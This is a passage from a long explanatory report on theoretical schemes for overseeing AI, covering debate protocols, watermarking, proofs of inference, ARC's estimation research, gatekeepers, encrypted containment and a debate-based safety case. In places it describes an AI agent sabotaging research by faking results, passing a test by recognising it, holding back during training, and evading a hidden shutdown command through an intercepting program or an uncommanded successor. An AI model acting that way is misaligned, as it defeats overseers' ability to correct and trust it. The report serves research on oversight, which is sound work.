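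To test the protocol, Guan and colleagues reused the digit-recognising judge from 2018 as the oracle. Each computation ran the judge on many random six-pixel views of one image and output whether most of its answers favoured a particular digit. The computations used between 2⁸ (256) and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle calls.

| Oracle calls in the computation | Calls the verifier checks | Verifier's time compared with running the computation | Prover's time compared with running the computation |
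|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The verifier saved running time only above about seven million calls, but the number of checks hardly changed with the size of the computation, because it depends on how robust the computation is. In a typical computation, about 31% of the oracle's answers would have to change to flip the majority. A false result therefore requires at least that share of wrong answers in the prover's record, and each random check misses them with a probability of at most 0.69. The probability that 76 checks all miss them is slightly less than 2⁻⁴⁰, the risk of error that Guan and colleagues allowed. A computation that could tolerate only 1% of wrong answers would need about 2,800 checks.

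Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the test was simple. They chose 50 images for which the majority was clear, so the results don't show that real tasks are robust. For a plain majority, the verifier could also skip the prover and estimate the answer by sampling about as many views himself. The protocol becomes useful only when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, and the ones tested did neither. They also didn't count the computation needed to save and restore the prover, though with a real model each restoration means copying its state. They knew of no earlier implementation of a relativizing protocol to compare with theirs.

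### Whether training finds the honest strategy

A proof that honesty is the winning strategy doesn't guarantee that a model will discover it in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to infer them from the verdicts. The paper constructs cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

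Wrong verdicts can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. Suppose the debaters would make at most five mistakes if the judge were perfect. In the worst cases that Lechner and colleagues construct, 100 wrong verdicts lead to on the order of 500 mistakes. A learner that sees labelled examples directly would make only about 130 in a comparable situation, ignoring constant factors. Nobody knows how closely the training of a large model resembles these worst cases.

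Even a debater that wins honestly can cause problems. Holland and colleagues show that it can choose among true arguments to pass on information unrelated to the question.

### Experiments with language models

Language models have mostly debated under looser rules than the theorems require. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) does give a proof, for the case where a person who sometimes makes mistakes questions a single model. For example, she might check a conference schedule for clashes by testing randomly chosen requirements, accepting it after enough successful checks and rejecting it if one fails. More checks catch more bad schedules but also give her more chances to misread a good one. If she does each check correctly 99% of the time, a perfect schedule may pass 50 checks only about 60% of the time.

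Zhang and colleagues ran their simulations without people, using one language model to question another about its answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the answering model was told to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected most of its attempts.

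The proof doesn't apply to these runs because it requires a known limit on how often a false claim can pass a check, however cleverly the prover answers. Checking a randomly chosen requirement of a schedule provides such a limit, but having a language model judge an argument doesn't.

A method close to debate has already helped to train DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. One model criticised mathematical proofs and another criticised the criticisms. Li and colleagues describe this as debate-like, but it didn't follow a protocol with a guarantee. It also dealt with mathematics, where experts largely agree on what counts as an error.

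Earlier experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate the answers to questions about stories the judges hadn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% without help.

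Zhang and colleagues note that debate's advantage over consultancy appears when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A well-trained consultant might be wrong much less often. The debates in these studies were also free-form arguments of a few rounds that didn't follow the rules the theorems depend on, so they are evidence that debate can help judges, but not that any of the proofs holds in practice.

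### The stage each scheme has reached

| Scheme | Stage in December 2026 | What holds it there |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with unlimited debaters (2018) | Idea | The theorem doesn't limit the debaters' work |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Feasibility proof | Debaters must work through the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Feasibility proof, with reservations | Finding Bob's strategy may take exponential time |
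| Debate with limited sensitivity (2026) | Feasibility proof | Nobody has reported running it |
| Single-prover proofs (July 2026) | Feasibility proof | They need a complete description of the task |
| Questioning by a fallible person (2026) | Feasibility proof | The task must supply limits on errors |
| Rewindable proofs (October 2026) | First implementation | The only test was a toy problem |

None of the proved protocols is in production use. DeepSeek trained a released model with its method, but the method has no proof whose conditions anyone could examine.

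The conditions that the proved protocols require may be a bigger obstacle than their running time. AISI expects most real computations to include at least one unstable step. For example, a model that misreads the question at the start will reach the wrong conclusion however much independent evidence it gathers afterwards. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

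Researchers could start to answer this without running any of the protocols. They could take questions that AI models already work on, break the answers into sub-claims, and count how many errors it would take to change each conclusion.

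## Other theoretical schemes and their present stage

Debate and related protocols help people check an AI model's answers. Theorists have also proposed ways to identify text that a model wrote (watermarking), to estimate from a model's internal numbers how often it would do something disastrous, and to keep a model confined until it passes a test. Of the schemes below, only watermarking is used in a leading AI product, and it has the least to do with controlling a powerful AI.

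| Scheme | What it would establish | Stage in December 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | A certain company's model wrote this text | Production use | Translating the text removes the mark |
| Proofs of inference | A certain model produced this answer | First implementation | Proving takes far longer than running the model |
| Estimation from weights | How often a model would do something dangerous | First implementation, on untrained networks | Trained networks |
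| Formal specification | A system stays within stated limits | First implementation for software, idea for powerful AI | An accurate model of the world |
| Encrypted containment | Nobody can use a model until it passes a test | Idea | Computation, and the test itself |

### Watermarking text

Scott Aaronson's watermark uses a secret key to compute a number r for each candidate for the next word. The model picks the candidate with the highest score, r^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability. Suppose "river" has a probability of 0.9 and "stream" has 0.1. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9, they score about 0.46 and 0.35, and the model writes "river". If the number for "stream" were 0.95, its score would be about 0.60, and the model would write "stream".

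Here is a short proof that this leaves the probabilities unchanged. A candidate with probability p scores below any given x with probability x^p. The other candidates' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so they all score below x with probability x^(1−p). The candidate's score has density p·x^(p−1) at x. Multiplying this density by x^(1−p) gives p for every x, so the candidate wins with probability p.

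To detect the mark, someone with the key looks up the numbers for the words in the text. In ordinary text, these numbers average about 0.5. If the model had two equally likely choices at each step, it took the word with the larger of two random numbers, and the larger number averages 2/3. Over 100 such words, the average for unmarked text stays below 0.59 about 99.9% of the time, while the average for marked text almost always exceeds it. When only one word makes sense, the model has no choice and the text carries no signal.

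Aaronson devised the scheme in 2022, and by 2024 Google was marking Gemini's text with a similar method, part of its SynthID system. The method needed no further theorems, and the delay of about two years matches the shortest in the cryptographic record.

OpenAI held back its own watermark partly because, as Aaronson recalls, it feared losing customers. The first company to adopt a watermark bears that risk alone, while much of the benefit goes to other people, such as teachers. Google's watermark hasn't helped teachers much so far, because they have to apply to use the detector and Google has approved few applicants.

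Some of Aaronson's alignment colleagues told him they wanted to stop a superintelligence, not catch students cheating. He answers that watermarking raises the general question of whether a developer can mark an AI system permanently. A related idea is to hide a shutdown command in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that even the model can't find it. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and others argued that this is possible for certain kinds of model if some well-known problems are hard to solve, but other researchers have since found technical gaps in the argument.

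A model might be able to defeat the command without finding it, either by running inside another program that intercepts any attempt to shut it down or by training a successor that lacks the command. Aaronson says nobody has yet formally defined a command that a model can't remove, or can remove only by becoming less capable.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A company might test one model for safety and then quietly serve its customers a cheaper one. To rule this out without publishing the weights, it could publish a hash of the tested model's weights and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof would show that a model whose weights match the hash gives that answer to the customer's question.

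Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, which suits the polynomial methods in GKR and its successors. Other steps, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, aren't polynomials. The prover typically looks these up in a published table of inputs and outputs, and proves that every pair it used appears in the table. It also has to round the weights to whole numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different model from the one researchers usually run.

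In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang proved that a pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) had been computed correctly. The proof took under 15 minutes to produce and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 Wenjie Qu and colleagues did the same for GPT-2, a 2019 model about a hundredth of that size, in less than 25 seconds. A pass through the larger model normally takes around a second on a good graphics card, so proving it took hundreds of times as long as running it. If proving time grows in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would take about 19 hours on the same equipment.

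An auditor who is allowed to see the weights can run the model again, which takes no more computation than the original answer. The proofs therefore justify their extra computation only when no auditor is acceptable to both sides. They also don't show whether the model is safe. If a dishonest model passed the company's tests, every proof would correctly identify it as the tested model.

### Estimating behaviour from a model's weights

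If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion conversations, a developer who tests it on a million will most likely miss it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, wants to calculate the probability of such behaviour from the model's weights, without having to observe an example.

The simplest case is a single artificial neuron that outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the exact average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random trials would typically miss this by about 0.006. In a network with many layers, the first layer's outputs do not follow a bell curve, so the calculation must also track how they are skewed and how they vary together.

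The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) reports that this works for wide networks with random weights. For layers of n neurons and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes on the order of n²/ε² steps to reach an error of ε, while ARC's method takes on the order of n/ε². With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did, though it often took longer to run because the researchers hadn't optimised the code. Using about as much arithmetic as N samples need, it could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

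Random networks don't do anything useful. Training creates patterns that the method leaves out unless someone specifies which ones to track. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hoped-for solution. Software would monitor the model during training, record each new structure as it forms, and use these records to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The developer would then train the model to reduce that estimate.

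The records must be short enough to use. Eric Neyman of ARC has asked whether a short summary of training can always replace the full history, and Aaronson has a possible counterexample based on RSA. Suppose the history is a huge number x, and each question is what remainder cˣ leaves when divided by N, for some number c. If N = 77 and x = 1,000,007, the number 47 is an adequate summary, because c⁴⁷ leaves the same remainder as cˣ for every c that shares no factor with 77. But finding 47 requires knowing that 77 = 7 × 11. When N has hundreds of digits, a short summary exists, but nobody knows how to find one without factoring N.

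#### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also assumes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this assumption into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits so that no two inputs give the same output.

A circuit on 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, about 1,024 of their outputs would also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. For some circuits none do, such as one that flips every bit, but the reason is obvious in that case.

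The conjecture is that such a reason always exists and is short enough to check. More precisely, it concerns circuits on 3n bits that never turn an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program accepts every such circuit when given a suitable hint of polynomial length, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

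Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that when a network never produces a certain output, the usual reason may be hopelessly obscure. With a student, John Dunbar, he worked out when the question makes sense for random neural networks. If the networks are exponentially wider than they are deep, the neuron's function has to average zero, or different inputs tend to give related outputs. The neuron above fails this test, but it passes if you subtract its average. (Aaronson's talk gives that average as 1/√π, but it is 1/√(2π).)

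*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics. Unlike debate or FHE, ARC's scheme might therefore never have a proof that it works in general. ARC could still find a checking program that seems to work, much as programmers use primality tests that haven't been proven fast.

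#### What ARC has and hasn't shown

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has concentrated on a more practical question. The center's *Competing with sampling* introduces it as the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any computation with a random input, some method that analyses the computation can estimate its average output at least as well as sampling can.

ARC also conjectured that the squared errors of analysis could always add up to a finite total. This is slightly stronger than matching sampling, whose squared error shrinks in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on as samples accumulate, numbers that add up to infinity. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, by Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (4 December 2026), reports that the conjecture holds in several cases, including estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. But an internal OpenAI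 model found a counterexample, so the conjecture is false in general. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires only that analysis match sampling.

Trained networks remain the main difficulty. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists them as an open problem, along with very deep and very narrow random networks. In January 2026 Hilton released a collection of tiny trained networks for researchers to practise on (*AlgZoo*). The largest that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and it had tried and failed to understand one with 432. Leading models may have trillions. ARC doesn't need people to understand its explanations, so software might handle larger networks, but ARC hasn't yet shown this. In June it also announced a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks with eight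 hidden layers, with at least $100,000 in prizes (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August, explains in *Returning to ARC* that its plan rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to hold, is that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network to behave that way. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI. He still considers ARC's plan the best backup in case present methods break down before then, which he thinks is 20–30% likely. If ARC fails, he thinks it may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

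### Checking systems against a formal specification

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system will always stay within safe limits. Suppose a controller halves any deviation in a power grid's frequency every second, while changes in demand add at most one unit. If the deviation is at most 10 now, it will be at most 10/2 + 1 = 6 a second later. By the same argument, it will never exceed 10. This proof covers every sequence of changes in demand within that limit, whereas a simulation covers only the sequences tested.

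But if a power station failure adds seven units, the deviation can reach 12. The arithmetic would still be correct, but it would rest on a false assumption about the grid.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest case for relying on such proofs. They point out that even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem, and that a 300-line program can check proofs in all of standard mathematics. They want computer chips, DNA synthesisers and other dangerous equipment to carry out only instructions that come with a proof of safety. They doubt that anyone could prove much about a large neural network directly, so they expect AI to replace it with ordinary programs whose properties can be proved. They call this approach the only path to guaranteed control of a very capable AI. Someone would still have to define "safe" for each machine, and the definition would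 have to cover the ways the machine could cause harm.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a more limited version with £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only after a small, trusted program has checked a proof that the probability of harm stays below a limit. AI models would help experts describe the relevant part of the world mathematically, including what counts as harm. The models would then train a controller and search for the proof.

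He hoped to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, and so persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. He estimated that they might agree if they expected the approach to make advanced AI safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, to deliver at least 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

The programme has since changed course twice because AI improved faster than he expected:

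- In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that general models would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.
- ARIA later dropped its planned second round of funding for physical systems such as grids, and moved its main demonstrations to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the original plan had assumed developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and that this had turned out to be wrong.

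Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, published a new plan in May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient by using AI to write and verify secure software. Securing software is a better understood problem. In an earlier American military programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, even on a helicopter. But people had to write the proofs, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the software.

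Ammann is betting that AI can now do most of that work. Rapid progress in AI has therefore made the proofs easier to produce but left less time to persuade anyone to require them. She also points out that whoever receives a proof needs to know that it describes the system in use, and mentions zero-knowledge proofs as one possible way to show this. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that the agency is still accepting proposals in cybersecurity and that some of the theory projects have closed. The programme ends in late 2027. If it succeeds, it will make software harder for a hostile AI to attack, but it is no longer meant to establish that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper.

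### Training an AI inside encryption

In 2010 Christiano proposed using fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) to contain an AI system. The developer would train and test the model entirely in encrypted form, so nobody could read its output and it couldn't manipulate anyone. The test would produce an encrypted 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The computer would multiply every weight by this result before anyone decrypted the model, so a model that failed would decrypt to all zeros.

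In 2026, a critic of the idea relied partly on two false claims to argue that it would need 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and so would arrive too late to matter.

The first is a formula, λ⁴ × 2^L, in which λ is the security level and L is the number of operations that must run one after another. Each additional operation doubles the work. At λ = 128 and L = 100, which is very few operations for training a model, the result is about 3 × 10³⁸, far outside the critic's own range. Bootstrapping avoids this growth, so a computation twice as long takes only about twice as much work.

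The critic also claimed that FHE wasn't yet commercially viable for any application. This is too broad, since Microsoft uses it in its password check and Apple uses it for private lookups. But both do small, fixed calculations, so they don't bring encrypted training much closer.

A slowdown of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times is still a reasonable estimate for today's technology. Google's encrypted fraud detector, a tiny model, ran 4,000 times slower than the original. If ordinary training takes three months and costs $100 million, a slowdown of 1,000 times would mean 250 years on the same machines, or $100 billion if the developer could spread the work over enough machines. So the conclusion still holds after both corrections for leading models in the next few years.

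It is less secure over a longer period. The critic conceded that special chips might reduce the slowdown to between 10 and 100 times. At 10 times, the same training would cost $1 billion. Geoffrey Irving thinks developers might accept a tenfold slowdown during a pause. Chips like Intel's Heracles run fully homomorphic encryption much faster than server processors do. But developers train AI on chips that are also far faster than server processors, so encrypted training would still be much slower than ordinary training.

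Secure multi-party computation (MPC) could be quicker than FHE. The critic expected MPC to multiply the computation required by another hundred, but that assumes that several organisations would run FHE jointly. They could instead split the model's weights among their servers, as the Danish farmers split their bids, without using FHE. No single organisation could then release the model, which also addresses the worry that whoever held the only key would have too much power. However, the servers would have to exchange data throughout training, and the organisations could still collude to release the model early.

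Even if encryption added no computation, the developer would still lack a reliable test. Since nobody could read the model's answers, a program would have to decide whether the model was safe, and nobody knows how to write that program. A model that recognised the test and behaved well until it ended would pass, and the developer would then decrypt it.

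## Whether the missing piece is efficiency or a definition

Encrypted training lacks a reliable test for the finished model. This fits Aaronson's suspicion that the hard part of alignment is saying what a proof should show. One way to check his suspicion is to list a single scheme's assumptions and ask what it would take to establish each one.

### What a debate safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2025 Marie Buhl and three colleagues at AISI published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper, and then staff reset the datacentre. The danger is that it might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results.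 The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training by debate has taught the agent to play the game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small after release, because the debates and the training continue.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim needs a standard of comparison, because people can't check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues use an imaginary process that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge consider each one. This would take too much work to run in practice, but debate should reach the same verdicts with far less.

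The fourth claim is partly arithmetic. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and at most one in 1,000 is bad, it can take about ten bad actions. If faking a convincing paper takes 50 bad actions, the agent is very unlikely to finish before the reset.

Some of the main assumptions behind these claims are about efficiency. Others are about models or people, and experiments could settle them. A few depend on terms that nobody has satisfactorily defined.

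| Claim | Assumption | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debaters with realistic computing power can play well enough | Cost |
| 1 | Ordinary training can find such debaters in a reasonable time | Cost |
| 1 | Further training would no longer improve them | Fact |
| 1 | They haven't avoided good strategies to stop training from reinforcing them | Fact |
| 1 | Nothing else has held training back, such as an agent that manipulates it | Fact |
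| 2 | Debate reaches the same verdicts as the full process | Cost |
| 2 | The full process reaches the truth | Fact |
| 2 | Small errors don't change the verdict (stability) | Definition |
| 2 | Judges don't make too many mistakes in the same direction | Definition, then fact |
| 2 | The model that stands in for the judges imitates them accurately | Fact |
| 3 | Continued training keeps up with changes in the agent's behaviour | Fact |
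| 4 | Sabotage takes many bad actions | Fact |
| 4 | Separate runs can't work together | Fact |
| 4 | An agent that answers correctly also acts as its developers intend | Definition |

Only three of the 14 assumptions are about efficiency, and three lack a settled definition. The other eight are factual claims that faster algorithms or better definitions wouldn't settle. Cryptography relies on factual assumptions too, such as the Danish farmers' trust that the server operators wouldn't collude. But an AI developer would have to recheck many of the alignment assumptions for every new model.

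Some of the facts will be hard to establish. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to show that a model hasn't avoided good strategies, and they call it "mostly a hunch" that this is the main way training could fail.

Some of the undefined terms are ordinary. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, but people can be honest and wrong. AISI wants a weaker definition that would let a model give its honest best guess when debate can't establish the right answer. Its "initial guess" at a definition is roughly that no small program of a certain kind should be able to tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than chance. If one could, the model could presumably have noticed its own mistakes. AISI also wants a definition of independent evidence, because ten papers that support a claim may amount to one piece of evidence if they all use the same data.

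### How long definitions took in cryptography

Cryptographers also started without definitions. Public-key encryption dates from 1976, but Goldwasser and Micali didn't define what it means to hide a message until 1982. Before then, according to *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004), people could trust a scheme only because clever attackers had failed to break it.

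The 1982 definition doesn't cover an attacker who can get other messages decrypted. The ElGamal encryption scheme meets the definition under a standard assumption, but as with early RSA, an attacker can still multiply an encrypted number by a factor she chooses. If she can get the result decrypted, she can divide it by that factor to recover the original number.

In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung published a definition in which the attacker may ask for decryptions until she receives the encrypted message she wants to read. Rackoff and Simon's 1991 definition lets her continue afterwards, with any message but that one. The same year, another group proposed that nobody should be able to turn an encrypted message into a related one. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) worked out which definitions imply which others, and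 showed that the two ideas from 1991 are equivalent against the strongest attack. In a 2004 talk, *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security*, Shoup reported that most cryptographers now accepted the stricter definition as the right one and that standards bodies demanded it.

Sometimes nobody noticed that a definition was missing. For decades, people who wanted to keep a message secret and also detect tampering used one method for each. Some ways of combining the two are insecure, but nobody published a definition of the combined goal until 2000. New definitions also contained mistakes. Rogaway recalls that he and Mihir Bellare published one for agreeing on temporary keys, and Rackoff soon described how a protocol could meet it and still be unsafe to use.

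Inefficiency remained a problem even after cryptographers had settled on definitions. Dent (2009), in *A Brief History of Provably-Secure Public-Key Encryption*, wrote that nobody had yet found a very efficient scheme with a strong proof based on a weak assumption.

| Goal | Proposed | First rigorous definition | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption that hides a message | 1976 | 1982 | 6 |
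| The same, when the attacker can get other messages decrypted | 1976 | 1991 | 15 |
| Arguments stable enough for debate | 2018 | 2023 | 5 |
| AI that accepts correction | 2015 | About 2025 | 10 |
| AI that acts as people intend | Early 2000s | None | More than 20 so far |

For the narrower goals, alignment researchers have taken about as long as cryptographers did, and their definitions are developing in a similar way. Theorists have proposed three more definitions of stability since the first in 2023. Li and colleagues showed that the 2025 version is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, which other theorists had already used to study how many questions a randomised check needs. They also showed that the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues is a special case. If a computation tolerates 31% wrong answers, its fractional block sensitivity is at most 1/0.31, or about 3.2. This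 agreement between definitions from different groups is a good sign, as it was in cryptography in 1998, but AISI still asks whether this notion of stability is the right one.

Counting from 1976, cryptographers took six years to define what it means for a message to be hidden. Alignment researchers have worked on their main goal for at least three times as long without an equivalent definition of "aligned". But few people worked on alignment for most of that time, and starting in 1976 makes cryptography look faster than it was, because people had already used ciphers for thousands of years without defining what they wanted from them.

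### When judges share a mistake

Suppose a developer asks judges 1,000 questions about a research paper and rejects the paper if most of the answers point to a flaw. If the judges made no mistakes, 811 answers would point to one. The developer would still reject the paper no matter which 310 answers (31%) were wrong, because at least 501 would point to a flaw. Guan and colleagues found about the same tolerance for wrong answers in their test with images of digits.

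Scattered mistakes do little harm here. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 200 will be wrong, and there is almost no chance of reaching 311. Even a 40% error rate is manageable, because asking nine people each question and taking the majority answer cuts it to about 27%, and asking 25 cuts it to 15%.

Now suppose that an impressive statistical analysis misleads everyone on 400 of the 811 questions that should reveal a flaw. Only 411 answers point to a flaw, so the developer accepts a bad paper. Asking 25 people each question doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake.

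A faster protocol wouldn't help either, because an honest prover also predicts the judges' mistakes. Every check passes, and the protocol correctly establishes that the judges would approve the paper.

This worry is realistic, since AISI describes human biases as highly correlated across judges. AI judges might make the problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with shared weights and training data may make mistakes that are more alike than people's. It also argues that training pushes an agent's errors towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

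AISI's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests a partial solution. Bob, the debater who argues against the claim, can overrule the judges on a limited share of questions. Alice wins only if her argument still holds after any changes he makes. If Bob could overrule 40% of the 1,000 answers, Alice could defend a paper only if at least 901 were in its favour. She would lose with the bad paper, but also with a good one that got 850 favourable answers.

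The post also points out that the limit has to be a share of a particular set of questions. People might be wrong on only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose their own questions and could steer nearly every debate to the ones people get wrong. So the assumption about judges needs a definition before anyone can test it.

Even with a definition, the error rate is hard to measure without an answer key. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to compare ordinary judges with teams of experts who take much longer. Another is to increase Bob's share until the system stops making progress on its task, then reduce it slightly. That would set his share at roughly the most that still allows progress, which may not be enough for safety.

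### Tasks that nobody can describe

Anyone who wants a proof that payroll software ran correctly already has the software. Chen and colleagues' verifier likewise has a full description of the computation but is too weak to run it. For a contract review, the description might be a list of passages and a rule for combining the lawyer's verdicts on them. But nobody can list the questions whose answers would show that a new method of training a superintelligence is safe.

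Chen and colleagues leave this as an open problem. More computing power wouldn't solve it, because nothing would specify what the verifier should compute. Even robustness is undefined without a description, since there is no fixed list of answers of which 31% could be wrong.

Li and colleagues' form of debate partly avoids the problem. Alice proposes the sub-claims as she goes, so people don't have to know how to do the task, but they still have to recognise when a set of sub-claims would settle the question.

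Buhl and colleagues' imaginary process can be applied to any question, because its only instruction is to consider every argument. But they have to assume that this leads to the truth, and they give two reasons it might not. Experts may know some things only from experience with many examples, and be unable to argue for them step by step. A dishonest debater might also use a word in one sense in one sub-claim and in another sense elsewhere, and a judge who sees only one of the sub-claims wouldn't notice.

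### Ruling out bad methods

Theorists can reply that an incomplete definition is still useful. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, ask only whether a model is passing up rewards it could have earned, which is precise enough to investigate without defining "scheming". One of their ideas is to stop training one debater and continue training its opponent. If the first debater's rewards barely fall, this is some evidence that it wasn't holding back.

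A definition can also expose a bad method before anyone relies on it. Soon after cryptographers defined encryption that also detects tampering, the US National Security Agency proposed a fast scheme for it. Rogaway broke the scheme in less than a day, and three other researchers broke it independently. He attributes this to the definition, which specified exactly what a successful attack had to do.

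Impossibility results can rule out many methods at once. A 2025 proof established that no single-prover method can relativize for every computation, and a year later Chen and colleagues restricted themselves to robust computations, where such methods can work. Researchers studying program obfuscation similarly moved to a weaker definition after Barak and colleagues proved the strongest one unachievable. Li and colleagues conclude from their lower bound that theorists must stop treating human judgment as a black box to make further progress. AISI is looking for more results like this, especially for tasks that developers want AI to do.

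Whether an impossibility result applies to real AI systems depends on how it simplifies them. The theorem that aligning AI to all human values is intractable assumes perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power. Even then, the information they must exchange grows at least in proportion to the number of values. Real people and models are more limited, so we shouldn't expect them to do better on the same problem. But the theorem covers the worst case, in which there could be a separate value for every possible state of the world. A coding assistant that has to respect ten values might face no serious obstacle.

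Eliminating bad methods also doesn't show that the remaining ones are safe. Buhl and colleagues' case applies only where serious harm requires many bad actions, which they doubt will be true of the most dangerous systems. If one bad action is enough to cause serious harm, a low error rate isn't sufficient, and the developer needs a guarantee that a model that behaves well in training will keep doing so afterwards.

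## Whether AI researchers and money can shorten the delay

The delays in cryptography date from a time when people did nearly all the work. Geoffrey Irving is betting that AI systems can now do much of the work for alignment. In the 80,000 Hours interview he argues that theory is potentially easier to automate than experiment, because a computer can check a proof. AI companies train models by rewarding good results, so models do best at tasks whose results a computer can check. People could then focus on finding the right definitions, while models suggest conjectures and prove or refute them.

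### Proving theorems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on about one in eleven. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, the cost per result, including failures, was about $1,000 to $11,000.

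djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that within a few months AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

The theorems about debate belong to theoretical computer science, and AI has solved major problems there too. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) highlights OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove it for as long as he had known her. In alignment theory, an OpenAI model has already refuted one of the Alignment Research Center's conjectures. The field's open problems may also be easier than famous ones, because far fewer people have tried them.

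Proving a theorem doesn't by itself produce a usable tool. The 2019 method for multiplying n-digit numbers takes about n·log n steps. One of OpenAI's results lowers the power of log n from 1 to about 0.9999999999999, which saves less than one step in a trillion for numbers with a billion binary digits. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he is sure people would find some if they understood the ideas.

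### What a proof checker leaves to people

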